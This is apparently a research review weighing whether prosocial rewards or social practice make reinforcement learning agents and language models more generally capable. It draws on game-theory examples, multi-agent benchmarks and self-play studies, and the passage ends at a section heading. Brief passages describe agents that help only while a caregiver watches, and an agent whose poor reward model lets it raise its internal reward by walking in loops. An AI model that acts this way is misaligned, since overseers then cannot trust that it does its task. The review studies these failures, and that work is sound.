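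Good marks could also make children more prosocial, since children who are doing well may find it easier to be generous. Gümüşçağlayan, Kıymık and Arslan (2026), in *My Teacher and Parents Make Me More Helpful Toward Others*, found a standardised effect of 0.22 between prosocial behaviour and achievement among 523 Turkish adolescents, but they measured everything at one time, so they can't tell which came first. Favini (2022), in *Longitudinal and reciprocal relations between adolescents' prosocial behavior, peer acceptance, self-efficacy beliefs*, followed pupils in Genzano over several years and found that prosocial behaviour contributed to marks only between seventh and eighth grade.

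*Why and How to Promote Adolescents' Prosocial Behaviors* (Caprara, Luengo Kanacri and colleagues, 2015) evaluated CEPIDEA, a school programme designed to make pupils more prosocial. It compared 151 pupils at a school that used the programme with 140 at a school that didn't. A year after the programme ended, pupils at the first school had become more prosocial and less physically aggressive relative to those at the second, and they had higher marks.

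With only one school in each group, the difference in marks might come from another difference between the schools, such as a new mathematics teacher. Caprara, Kanacri and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in an earlier evaluation by comparing classes within one school, and also found higher marks. But teachers helped deliver the programme and gave the marks, so they may have expected more of the pupils who took part.

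CEPIDEA also taught much more than care. Its 16 weekly sessions covered prosocial values, managing emotions, empathy and taking other people's perspectives, communication, and civic engagement. A pupil who learns to stay calm when frustrated will probably do better at algebra, whether or not they become kinder. Other social and emotional learning programmes have the same problem. Caprara and colleagues note that many of them use "prosocial" to cover socially competent behaviour in general. Durlak and colleagues (2011) pooled many such programmes, which gives a better estimate of the whole package's effect but can't separate the effect of care from that of self-control. A better comparison would give a second group the same lessons in managing emotions and communicating, without the lessons about helping others.

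### From lineages and classrooms to trained agents

If more intelligent mothers lose fewer babies, natural selection makes their descendants more intelligent over many generations, but it doesn't make the mothers themselves more intelligent. Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself, usually without enlarging its network. McNally and colleagues' simulation shows when the benefit of additional nodes outweighs their disadvantages, but AI developers normally fix a network's size before training it to help anyone. A closer equivalent of evolution would be to train many different agents, keep those that were best at looking after others, and build the next generation from them. This would select for general intelligence if good care required it, as would any equally demanding task.

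Human cultural learning is even less direct evidence about artificial agents. If people became good at physics largely by learning from one another, an artificial agent could get much of the same benefit from what people have written. Language models already learn from this writing without first having to care about the people who produced it.

Graders may reward a kind manner as well as a correct answer, whether they are marking a student's work or a language model's. Tests of general capability should therefore use answers that a computer can check.

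## Do prosocial rewards make reinforcement learning agents more capable?

A prosocial reward can increase an agent's own payoff. The simplest case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

Suppose a selfish agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p. Stag is worth 4p to it on average and hare is worth 3, so it hunts stag only if p is above 3/4. An agent that weights both rewards equally, as at θ = 45°, values each outcome at the average of the two. If one hunts stag and the other hare, that average is 1.5. Stag is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so the agent hunts stag whenever p is above 3/8. It accepts more risk partly because choosing hare might leave its partner hunting stag alone.

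In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied how such agents learn from each other. Each agent gives its partner's reward a weight of α and its own a weight of 1 − α. With the payoffs above, an agent hunts stag when p exceeds 3(1 − α)/4. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player game of this type, raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. If one player's α is high enough, the pair ends up hunting together from almost any starting beliefs.

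For example, suppose both agents start at p = 0.6 and change their estimate by 0.1 each time they see what the other does. Two selfish agents hunt hare forever and get 3 each per round. If one of them instead weights both rewards equally, it hunts stag alone for two rounds and gets nothing. By then its selfish partner's estimate has risen to 0.8, while its own has fallen to 0.4, which is still above 3/8, so both hunt stag from the third round onwards. After eight rounds the prosocial agent has earned as much as it would have in the selfish pair, and after that it earns more. If they had started at 0.5, the prosocial agent would have switched to hare before its partner switched to stag, and both would have kept hunting hare.

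So someone who cares only about their own agent's reward could have a good reason to make it prosocial. But the prosocial agent isn't any better at hunting. Both agents could choose stag from the start, and the prosocial reward only changes which choice they learn to make. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention other methods that make agents optimistic, and these can also steer them towards the better outcome without rewarding them for their partner's payoff.

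### When the stag is harder to catch

Peysakhovich and Lerer also ran experiments with learning agents. In the basic two-player game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success. In groups of five, the effect of making only one agent prosocial depended on who played with whom. It greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt stag when that agent played with four others who didn't play with each other, but it had little influence when all five played with each other.

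Coordination was even harder in another game. Each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. With A = 2, five players who all choose 5 get 5 each, but if one chooses 0, the other four get −5 each. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

The remaining games required agents to learn sequences of moves. In one game, two agents on a small grid could collect plants for 1 point or step onto a stag together for 5 points each, but an agent that met the stag alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearest agent. Making one agent prosocial made little difference, because early in training the agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it. Making both agents prosocial gave the agent that wasn't being chased a reason to help. When Peysakhovich and Lerer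 made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it. Two agents moving at random almost never stepped onto the stag at the same time, so the reward had almost no successes to reinforce.

Prosocial agents also did better in a version of the video game Pong, learning from raw screen pixels. Both players gained 1 point whenever either hit the ball, and a player who let it pass gave the other a penalty that grew with the length of the rally. A selfish player therefore had a reason to avoid long rallies. Longer rallies could come from better control of the ball or just from more willingness to continue, and the score doesn't separate these explanations. Testing the trained agents in ordinary Pong would have helped to distinguish them.

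Being prosocial also has risks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that McNally and colleagues used, an agent that weights both players' rewards equally always cooperates, so a defector can take 7 points per round and leave it with 1. In a stag hunt, a prosocial agent gains nothing by setting an example to a partner that can't learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoided giving the partner's reward more weight than the agent's own (α above 0.5), because an agent that values its own reward too little may learn behaviour that is bad for both players.

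### How much reward should agents share?

In the Coins experiments, McKee and colleagues trained the agents by self-play, in which each agent plays with copies of itself. Prosocial pairs raised their joint score, while selfish pairs stayed around zero. Both kinds of agent had equally little variety in their partners, so the difference must come from the reward. When people later played with the agents, they preferred the prosocial ones. They also preferred a selfish agent that made half of its moves at random to one that played properly, presumably because the random moves made it worse at taking their coins.

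*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) compared different amounts of reward sharing across nine social dilemmas. Each agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The columns below show how much another agent's point was worth to an agent relative to its own, where 0 is selfish and 1 is a fully common reward. In a group of five, θ = 45° corresponds to 0.25.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
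|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open (apples regrow if agents leave some) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up (apples grow if agents clean a river) | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining (gold needs several miners) | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement (tokens gain value when given away) | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Sharing some of the reward helped in every game, but sharing all of it wasn't always best. In Clean Up, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning, so selfish agents let the river fill with waste, which stops the apples from growing. Agents that valued a companion's point at half of their own collected nearly twice as much as agents with a fully shared reward.

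Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose five agents have rewards that fluctuate independently and by the same amount. If an agent learns from the sum of all five rewards instead of its own, the effect of its action stays the same size but the variance is five times as large, so it needs about five times as many attempts to detect the effect equally reliably. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the same reason for expecting prosocial agents to learn more slowly when their actions have little influence on others.

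OpenAI's developers dealt with this problem when they trained agents for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, they used a setting called team spirit, τ:

reward = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team's average reward

They ultimately wanted τ = 1, so that every hero would play for the team. But they found that a lower value early in training made the learning signal less noisy and rewarded agents more clearly for improving at individual fighting. This fits poorly with the claim that care raises intelligence, because the more selfish reward taught basic skills better.

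A prosocial reward can still teach an agent something that a selfish one wouldn't. Agents in Clean Up had no reason to learn to clean until their reward included the apples that others ate. In the 2020 experiments by McKee and colleagues, agents with higher (more prosocial) angles were also more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples, so they prevented shortages instead of responding to them. But a direct reward for cleaning could teach an agent the same skill without rewarding it for what others gain.

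### Agents that neglect their own task

With a common reward, an agent can do nothing and still be rewarded for its companions' work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Altruistic agents can have the opposite problem of working for others and neglecting the task that would earn their own reward. Guo and colleagues observed altruists leaving apples for others to pick, which lowered the total harvest. In extreme cases, agents might not collect any apples.

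A high group score can therefore hide very narrow individual skills. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive group of five in Clean Up collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest collected a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Another group shared both jobs almost equally and collected about 12% less. Its agents were averse to inequity and judged how the others were doing partly by what those others could expect in future. An agent from the second group would probably be more useful in a new group, because it could both clean and harvest.

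In their 2020 experiments, McKee and colleagues tested whether mixing social preferences could prevent this kind of specialisation. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play together. In some populations, every agent had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. In their version of Clean Up, mixed populations averaging 75° collected 1,939 points, compared with 564 for uniform altruists at 90°. The mixed populations also divided the points much more equally. In the apple-gathering game, they collected fewer points than the altruists (1,168 compared with 1,553), but again shared the points more equally.

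McKee and colleagues used median return, the reward of the population's middle agent, as a sign of how general the agents' skills were. In the apple-gathering game, median return across all the angles they tried was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Clean Up, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. They concluded that agents trained in mixed populations learn more general policies.

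However, this comparison changes both the variety of angles and their average. The uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed ones averaged 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed 75° groups might have succeeded because of their variety or because 75° is a better angle. The two types can be compared directly only at 45°. In the apple-gathering game, mixed populations at 45° collected 764 and uniform ones 666, a small difference given how much the mixed populations varied. In Clean Up, both collected almost nothing.

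Mixed populations with a higher average angle tended to have a higher median return in both games. More variety helped slightly in the apple-gathering game, but mainly when the average angle was high. The prosocial reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the variety. But these agents played only with members of their own population, so the experiments don't show how well they would have done with agents from other populations.

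### Meeting strangers

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents together in games from a set called Melting Pot, then tested them with unfamiliar agents in more than 80 situations. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward did worse overall than agents trained to maximise their own. The game Clean Up was an exception, presumably because selfish agents are so bad at it. Leibo and colleagues attribute the overall result to the difficulty of working out which agent's actions earned a shared reward (credit assignment) and to agents that learn to do little because they are rewarded for others' work (lazy agents).

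The scoring may exaggerate the disadvantage. The main score averages the rewards of the agents under test and leaves out the strangers' rewards, so an agent that gives way to a stranger loses points even if it plays skilfully. Melting Pot also deliberately penalises a fixed division of labour, by filling the whole group with copies of a single agent in some tests. If a trained group consisted of cleaners and eaters, copies of an eater would let the river fill with waste, and copies of a cleaner would leave the apples uneaten. The results are still poor evidence that caring about a group teaches agents to deal with strangers.

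A later competition used the same kind of test, with 23 teams and 51 situations that the entrants hadn't seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated each entry's abilities from its performance in situations that made different demands. Entries that were better at cooperating sometimes scored higher overall, but some low-scoring entries cooperated better than those ranked above them. The top entries were more likely to do well where cooperation wasn't needed. The winner used rules written for particular games.

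Training with varied partners might help an agent deal with strangers, whatever the agent's own reward. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* trained agents with social value orientation angles from −15°, which is slightly spiteful, to 75° or 90°. It then trained one selfish agent against these partners and, for comparison, another against selfish partners, and tested both on strangers from Melting Pot. The scores below run from 0 for the worst agent in each test situation to 1 for the best.

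| Game | Varied training partners | Selfish training partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken (similar to the snowdrift game) | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms (some feed the eater, others feed companions) | 0.619 | 0.612 |

In the stag hunt, the selfish partners always chose the safe option, so an agent trained with them learned to do the same. An agent trained with the varied partners, some of which cooperated, learned to cooperate with cooperators and play safe with the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each varied partner did much the same thing whatever the other player did. The best reply to such a partner is to defect, so the agent learned to defect against everyone, which works badly against new partners that retaliate.

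The paper claims better results with unfamiliar partners only "in some situations", and even the improvement in the stag hunt is small. The agent had no prosocial reward of its own, so any gains can't have come from one. Prosocial rewards were useful for producing a wider range of partners for it to practise with.

### A hundred new kitchens

Training in varied environments seems to help more. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked. Most earlier methods trained an agent in one kitchen and varied its partner. Jha and colleagues instead had each agent practise only with a copy of itself, in a stream of kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts.

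They then tested the agents with new partners in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained by two methods that varied the partners' behaviour in a single kitchen scored zero in all of them. These agents had learned sequences of moves that worked in one place, such as walking to a particular square and picking something up. The agents trained in many kitchens had learned something closer to the task and could cope with new layouts and new partners. Further training in one kitchen made these agents better there with new partners, but worse in the other new kitchens.

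The agents trained in many kitchens also did well with people. 80 participants played with several kinds of agent in two kitchens that these agents hadn't seen in training. They scored higher than agents trained in the test kitchen with a wide range of partners. The best method developed for single kitchens, which also trained in the test kitchen, scored higher than both. But participants found the agents trained in many kitchens more adaptable and less frustrating, and those agents bumped into them less often.

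All the agents in this comparison received the same shared reward, so the reward can't explain why only some of them generalised. Jha and colleagues point out that varied training environments also help robots that work alone. The agents that generalised seem to have improved because they couldn't memorise one kitchen, and an agent cooking only for itself might benefit just as much. Jha and colleagues also note that similar training could produce machines able to harm people they have never met.

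### Helping when nobody is watching

An agent can also stop helping when the people who rewarded it leave. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied this with a simulated caregiver. In one experiment, a boulder blocks another agent's path to a green square. The learner can move the boulder, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the other agent reaches the square. An ordinary agent learned to help but stopped after the caregiver left, because moving around slightly reduced its reward and helping no longer earned any.

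A second agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, its predictions replaced the rewards, and the agent kept helping in newly generated grids. Yoshida and Man's agents also helped only when the partner's condition affected their own drive, but the experimenters built in that concern, while this agent learned what to value from the caregiver's approval.

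This method might also let an agent improve at harder tasks, because recognising success is often easier than knowing how to achieve it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used a caregiver's approval to train a learner to reach a green square past one obstacle, then let it practise alone in grids with five obstacles. Guided only by its internal reward, it did almost as well as an agent that still had the caregiver. But the learner in this test was reaching its own goal, not helping anybody. The benefit came from having a good model of the reward, and the reward need not be prosocial.

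An agent can learn the wrong thing from a poor model. When the experimenters gave the extra network only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops, and its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often. An agent with a similarly poor model of helping could earn more and more internal reward without helping anyone.

### Nobody left to help

The evidence gets weaker as the tests come closer to measuring general capability:

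| Kind of result | What experiments have found | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kinder behaviour | Agents spare a partner's coins, clean the river and move boulders for others | Prosocial reward |
| Higher group score | Large gains in many social dilemmas, though full sharing is sometimes worse than partial sharing | Prosocial reward, mostly by changing what agents aim for |
| Skill with strangers | Mixed results, with group-rewarded agents worse overall in Melting Pot | Variety of kitchens and sometimes of partners |
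| Skill at tasks where nobody needs help | No direct test | Unknown |

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained reinforcement learning agents with a prosocial reward and then tested them on solitary tasks. Recent work still uses social tests. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), for example, bases the strength of a guilt-like penalty on research on human guilt, then checks whether agents choose as people do in a lottery that affects others.

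One practical reason for this gap is that most of these agents are small networks that learn a single game from scratch. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent can't simply move from one Melting Pot game to another, because what it sees and the actions it can take may be different. An agent trained in Clean Up has no way to attempt an algebra problem, so we would learn nothing about its reward from its failure to solve one.

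A fairer test would keep the same screen and controls but remove the other players. An experimenter could train agents in Clean Up at θ = 0°, 45° and −45°, using the last as a control for the effect of keeping track of others. The experimenter could then put each agent alone in a maze made from the same walls and apples and measure how quickly it learns to navigate. All three would need equal practice at moving around, since an agent that spent its training cleaning the river might do badly in the maze only because it had seldom looked for apples.

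## Does practice in dealing with others carry over to unrelated tasks?

Unlike agents that learn a single game from scratch, language models can attempt almost any task that can be written as text. Researchers can therefore train a language model on a game and then test it on mathematics.

Experiments with learning agents can also test whether any link between care and intelligence comes from practice in working out what others are thinking. This is difficult whatever the motive, whether a poker player is guessing what an opponent is hiding or a nurse is guessing what a patient is too embarrassed to mention. If the practice is what builds general skill, caring would add nothing, and a model that plays only to win should improve as much as one that tries to help.

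### From poker to algebra

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a simplified form of poker), and a negotiation over resources. They scored all three as zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each model trained by self-play, so its opponent was always as good as itself, and it received a reward only at the end of each game. The training included no mathematics or science questions.

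Kuhn Poker shows what such a game demands. The pack has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and a player who bets adds a second chip. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if the opponent has the jack and loses 2 if the opponent has the king, so if p is the chance of a jack, calling is worth

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

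on average. This is better than −1 when p is above 1/4. If the opponent always bets with a king, and bets with a jack a fraction b of the time, then p is b/(1 + b), and the player should call when b is above 1/3. Playing well therefore means estimating how often the opponent bluffs. It gives the player no reason to care how the opponent fares.

Going first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so the training method subtracts the average score for that game and role from each result. If first players score 0.3 on average, a win (1) counts as 0.7 and a draw (0) as −0.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%.

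Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. In the model names below, 4B means four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
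|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The largest gain was 10.5 percentage points, and poker alone produced 9.4 of those points. But the last two models in the table, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may have mainly taught the base models to reason step by step before answering, which the other two already did.

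To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model under study went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It looked for regularities in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. It calculated expected values, as in the poker example, in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These rates are consistent with habits carrying over from the games, though many mathematics problems call for going through cases anyway.

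The gains also depended on the opponent. A model that practised against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the benchmarks than the self-play model. Training against an opponent that made random moves collapsed. This is some evidence that the gains weren't the kind that random rewards can produce in certain models. It also fits the Machiavellian account of primate intelligence.

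### A smaller gain the second time

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated this training on Qwen3-4B-Base using the original code. The model's average on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original study. About half of the smaller gain came from a single mathematics test. The untrained model's scores also differed between the two studies. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, it scored 42.4% for Liu and colleagues and 50% for Feng and colleagues. In *STRATAGEM*, self-play lowered the AMC-23 score from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems.

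Feng and colleagues think that skill at games often fails to transfer for two reasons. First, a reward for winning doesn't distinguish good reasoning from a rule of thumb that happens to work, so a model can win with rules that mean nothing elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". Second, the rules of a game stay fixed, whereas each step in a long mathematics problem changes what remains to be solved, so a model can win games without learning to build on its own earlier conclusions.

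Their solution was to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning and to adjust the learning signal accordingly:

signal = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

A is the result of the game compared with the average for that role. φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops over the game. Suppose two players both win, with A = 1. One reasons that kings usually win and repeats this each turn, so φ is 0.1 and ψ is −0.5. Its signal is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and it learns nothing from the win. The other lists the cases and builds on them, so φ is 0.9, ψ is 0.5 and the signal is 1. Oddly, if both players lose with the same reasoning, so that A = −1, the formula discourages the careful player more, with a signal of −0.8 compared with −0.2 for the careless player.

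With these changes, the average rose to 43.3%, well above the repeated version but slightly below what Liu and colleagues reported for the original. On a programming test, the untrained model scored 67.9%, ordinary self-play raised this to 77.4%, and the adjusted version added only half a point more.

The improvement over ordinary self-play came from grading the reasoning, and GPT-4 could grade a model's reasoning about a solitary puzzle in the same way. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier project, ViGaL, in which a model that learned visual games on its own also got better at mathematics. None of these comparisons is between a model trained against an opponent and one trained on an equally difficult solitary puzzle, so the benefit might come from difficult practice of any kind rather than from dealing with others.

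### Opponents or partners?

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between competitive and cooperative practice. Its cooperative game was a small version of Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other limited hints about which cards to play, and both get 1 point whenever either plays a card correctly. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which already reasons before it answers, on Hanabi, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker, or all three.

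They then tested each model on seven benchmarks in mathematics and question answering. Each model worked alone, in a debating team where agents argue opposite sides before a judge, and in a cooperative team where agents work through the problem in conversation. The table shows average scores. The SPIRAL row gives the scores of a model trained by Liu and colleagues' method.

| Practice | Alone | Debating team | Cooperative team |
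|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74% | 72.45% | 79.14% |
| SPIRAL (competitive games) | 63.75% | 73.41% | 80.05% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54% | 75.01% | 80.15% |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38% | 74.54% | 81.54% |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | not reported | 75.24% | 80.34% |
| Hanabi | 62.05% | 73.70% | 81.54% |
| All three games | 62.79% | 75.96% | 82.15% |

When the model worked alone, practice on a competitive game gave the best results, and Hanabi ranked between tic-tac-toe and poker. In the debating team, practice on either competitive game worked better than practice on Hanabi, but practice on all three games worked best. Practice on all three also worked best in the cooperative team, where Hanabi and poker tied for second.

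Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are needed for cooperative tasks, because the model trained on both competitive games scored 1.81 points below the one trained on all three. But training on poker alone worked as well as training on Hanabi, the cooperative game. Adding tic-tac-toe is unlikely to remove a skill that poker had taught, so differences of about a point may well be chance.

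The tests are small enough for this to be likely. In the cooperative team, the Hanabi model's advantage over the tic-tac-toe model came entirely from two more correct answers on each of two tests, one with 30 problems and the other with 40. It scored the same or slightly lower on the other five tests. The model trained on all three games also played three times as many games as the models trained on one, so the comparison isn't matched.

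The scores from working alone come closest to testing general capability, and they are less impressive than the averages suggest. Most of the Hanabi model's 1.31-point gain came from one set of algebra questions, on which it scored 48.0%, compared with 39.8% for the untrained model. The untrained model scored 80.7% on the same questions in the debating team, where Yuan and colleagues used different evaluation software, so its low solo score may partly reflect how the software extracted its answers. On the graduate-level science questions, every model that had practised games scored lower alone than the untrained model.

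The gains in teams were larger, but some of them came from better teamwork, which makes a model more useful but not necessarily better at science. In Hanabi, the model learned to reason about why its partner had given a particular hint. In the cooperative team, it considered whether a teammate who had given an answer without ending the conversation was unsure. When Yuan and colleagues classified the debating team's mistakes on the science questions, failures such as ignoring another agent or drifting off the task fell by 11.5 percentage points.

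### Training in theory of mind

Games train theory of mind only indirectly. Other researchers have trained it directly, and their work is relevant to the argument that an agent that has to understand people will become more capable in general.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions about short stories. In most of the stories, people move objects while others are out of the room. The questions nest one belief inside another. An example of a third-order question is "Where does Ann think Bob thinks Cara thinks the key is?" The models received a reward for correct answers in the right format.

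On fourth-order questions, one level deeper than any in the training set, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 24% to 86%. The best model reached 95%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. But the smaller models had almost stopped explaining their answers. One wrote 88% less than before while its accuracy on a standard benchmark nearly doubled. In a published example, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and went straight to the answer.

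The best 7B model did seem to have learned to track beliefs. When Lu and colleagues gave its written reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 31% to 92%. Its accuracy was still 77% when they removed the concluding sentences from the reasoning.

Lu and colleagues also gave the models 1,319 school mathematics problems, a rare test of whether training in understanding people helps with something unrelated. All five models scored 0.3 to 2.8 points lower than before training, which Lu and colleagues treat as no real change. Earlier training on logic puzzles had improved a 7B model's performance on competition mathematics, so practice with puzzles seems to have transferred, unlike practice with beliefs. Fine-tuning on the correct answers, without written reasoning, did about as well on the theory-of-mind tests but reduced the mathematics scores to nearly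 zero, probably because the models learned to answer in a word or two.

The models may have learned patterns in the stories instead of theory of mind, in which case their mathematics scores are weak evidence about the value of understanding people. Sarangi and Salam (2025) found strong evidence of this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three theory-of-mind datasets, then tested it on a fourth. The original model scored 59.2% on the fourth when told to reason step by step, and the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%.

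The benefit disappeared when only the type of question changed. A model trained on conversations that people join and leave improved from 27% to 91.5% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs. When asked to list who knew a fact in the same sort of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the 43% it scored before training.

On the nested questions, a model trained on first-, second- and third-order questions got 73% of first-order ones right and 94% of fourth-order ones, which it had never practised. Another, trained only on fourth-order questions, fell from 66% to 35% on first-order ones. These results are even stranger, because someone who can follow what four people think about each other's beliefs should have no trouble with one person's. Sarangi and Salam suspect that computer-generated stories contain regularities that help more with higher-order questions. The fourth-order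 questions in Lu and colleagues' study came from the same kind of generator.

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent shortcuts by writing harder questions. They trained Qwen3 models on 700 of them and rewarded each stage of the reasoning: noticing social cues, interpreting them, identifying people's goals and choosing a response. Across eight benchmarks, the 8B model's average rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to 70.0%, so the harder questions probably account for most of the gain.

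One of the published questions raises doubts about what this training rewards. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the model has to choose the most likely destination. According to the answer key, it's a museum tour. The trained model reached this answer by supposing that Isabella would compromise with her mother, who isn't part of the invitation. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, chose the rainforest and was marked wrong.

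All eight benchmarks concern social reasoning, so the gains show that practice with some social questions can help with others, but not whether it helps with mathematics or programming.

### Does general reasoning help with people?

Models that are good at formal reasoning don't automatically do well on social questions. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, two reasoning models from 2025, scored 87% and 88% on questions like those of Lu and colleagues, but only about 60% on a harder set by Wu and colleagues, on which human experts scored 89%.

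Qwen3 allows a more direct comparison because users can switch its written reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised the average across the eight social benchmarks by 3.1 points for the 4B model, 1.0 for the 8B and 1.9 for the 32B, but reasoning lowered the 8B model's score on a test about people's motives from 79% to 69%.

Reasoning seems to make models somewhat less prone to distraction. Wu and colleagues added irrelevant details to 40 stories that both DeepSeek-R1 and their own 8B model had understood. The two models had similar accuracy on the altered stories, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more to reach its answers.

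These results suggest that social and formal reasoning can improve fairly separately in language models. A prosocial objective could make a model much better at understanding people without changing its mathematical ability.

### Games where caring makes no difference

It is tempting to treat Hanabi as the caring game and poker as the selfish one. But the formula for social value orientation shows that neither tests care. In a zero-sum game, the other player's reward is always the negative of one's own, so the objective becomes

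u = r(own) · (cos θ − sin θ)

In a zero-sum game, a selfish player (0°) maximises its own reward and a spiteful one (−45°) maximises 1.41 times its own reward, so the best strategy is the same for both. A player that cares equally about both sides (45°) has an objective that is always zero, so it learns nothing from winning or losing.

In Hanabi, both players get the same reward, and the minus sign becomes a plus:

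u = r(own) · (cos θ + sin θ)

Hanabi players share a score, so weighting a player's own reward and its partner's by an angle only multiplies that score, by 1 at 0° (only its own reward counts), 1.41 at 45° (both count equally) and 1 at 90° (only its partner's counts). A player that cares nothing for its partner therefore has the same reason to give good hints as one that cares only about its partner. It has to understand what its partner knows, but it would give up nothing to make the partner better off. Comparing Hanabi with poker contrasts shared and opposing interests, but the games also differ in their rules, length and the kind of reasoning they require.

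A game can test whether players care about each other only if their rewards differ without being exact opposites. Suppose Ann has wood worth 5 to her and 9 to Bob, and Bob has gold worth 7 to him and 10 to Ann. If they swap, Ann gains 5 and Bob gains 2. If each player wants only their own gain, both will accept. If the winner is whoever gains more, Bob will refuse, because he would gain 3 less than Ann. If Bob has nothing to offer, Ann will give him the wood only if she cares about him, because she loses 5 so that he can gain 9.

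Researchers could train three copies of a model on this game, each with a different objective, and then give them the same mathematics exam. The prosocial copy might well do worst, because its practice would be less demanding. Two players who both want the largest total can tell each other what the goods are worth to them and give each item to whoever values it more, so neither has to detect bluffing. Similarly, in the simulated evolution of cooperating networks, players that cared about the joint payoff could have managed without any intelligence. A prosocial objective would provide equally demanding practice only if the other player's needs were hard to discover.

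## Does training language models in beneficial traits raise their general ability?

The best evidence that good values might make a language model more capable comes from the OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues. They trained a model partly on beneficial traits, and it scored higher than its matched baseline on science, mathematics and programming. They were mainly studying conduct, and tested capability to check that it hadn't fallen. They conclude only that better conduct need not reduce capability. The higher scores may not be due to concern for others, because the training covered far more than that.

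### Fifteen traits and 620 robots

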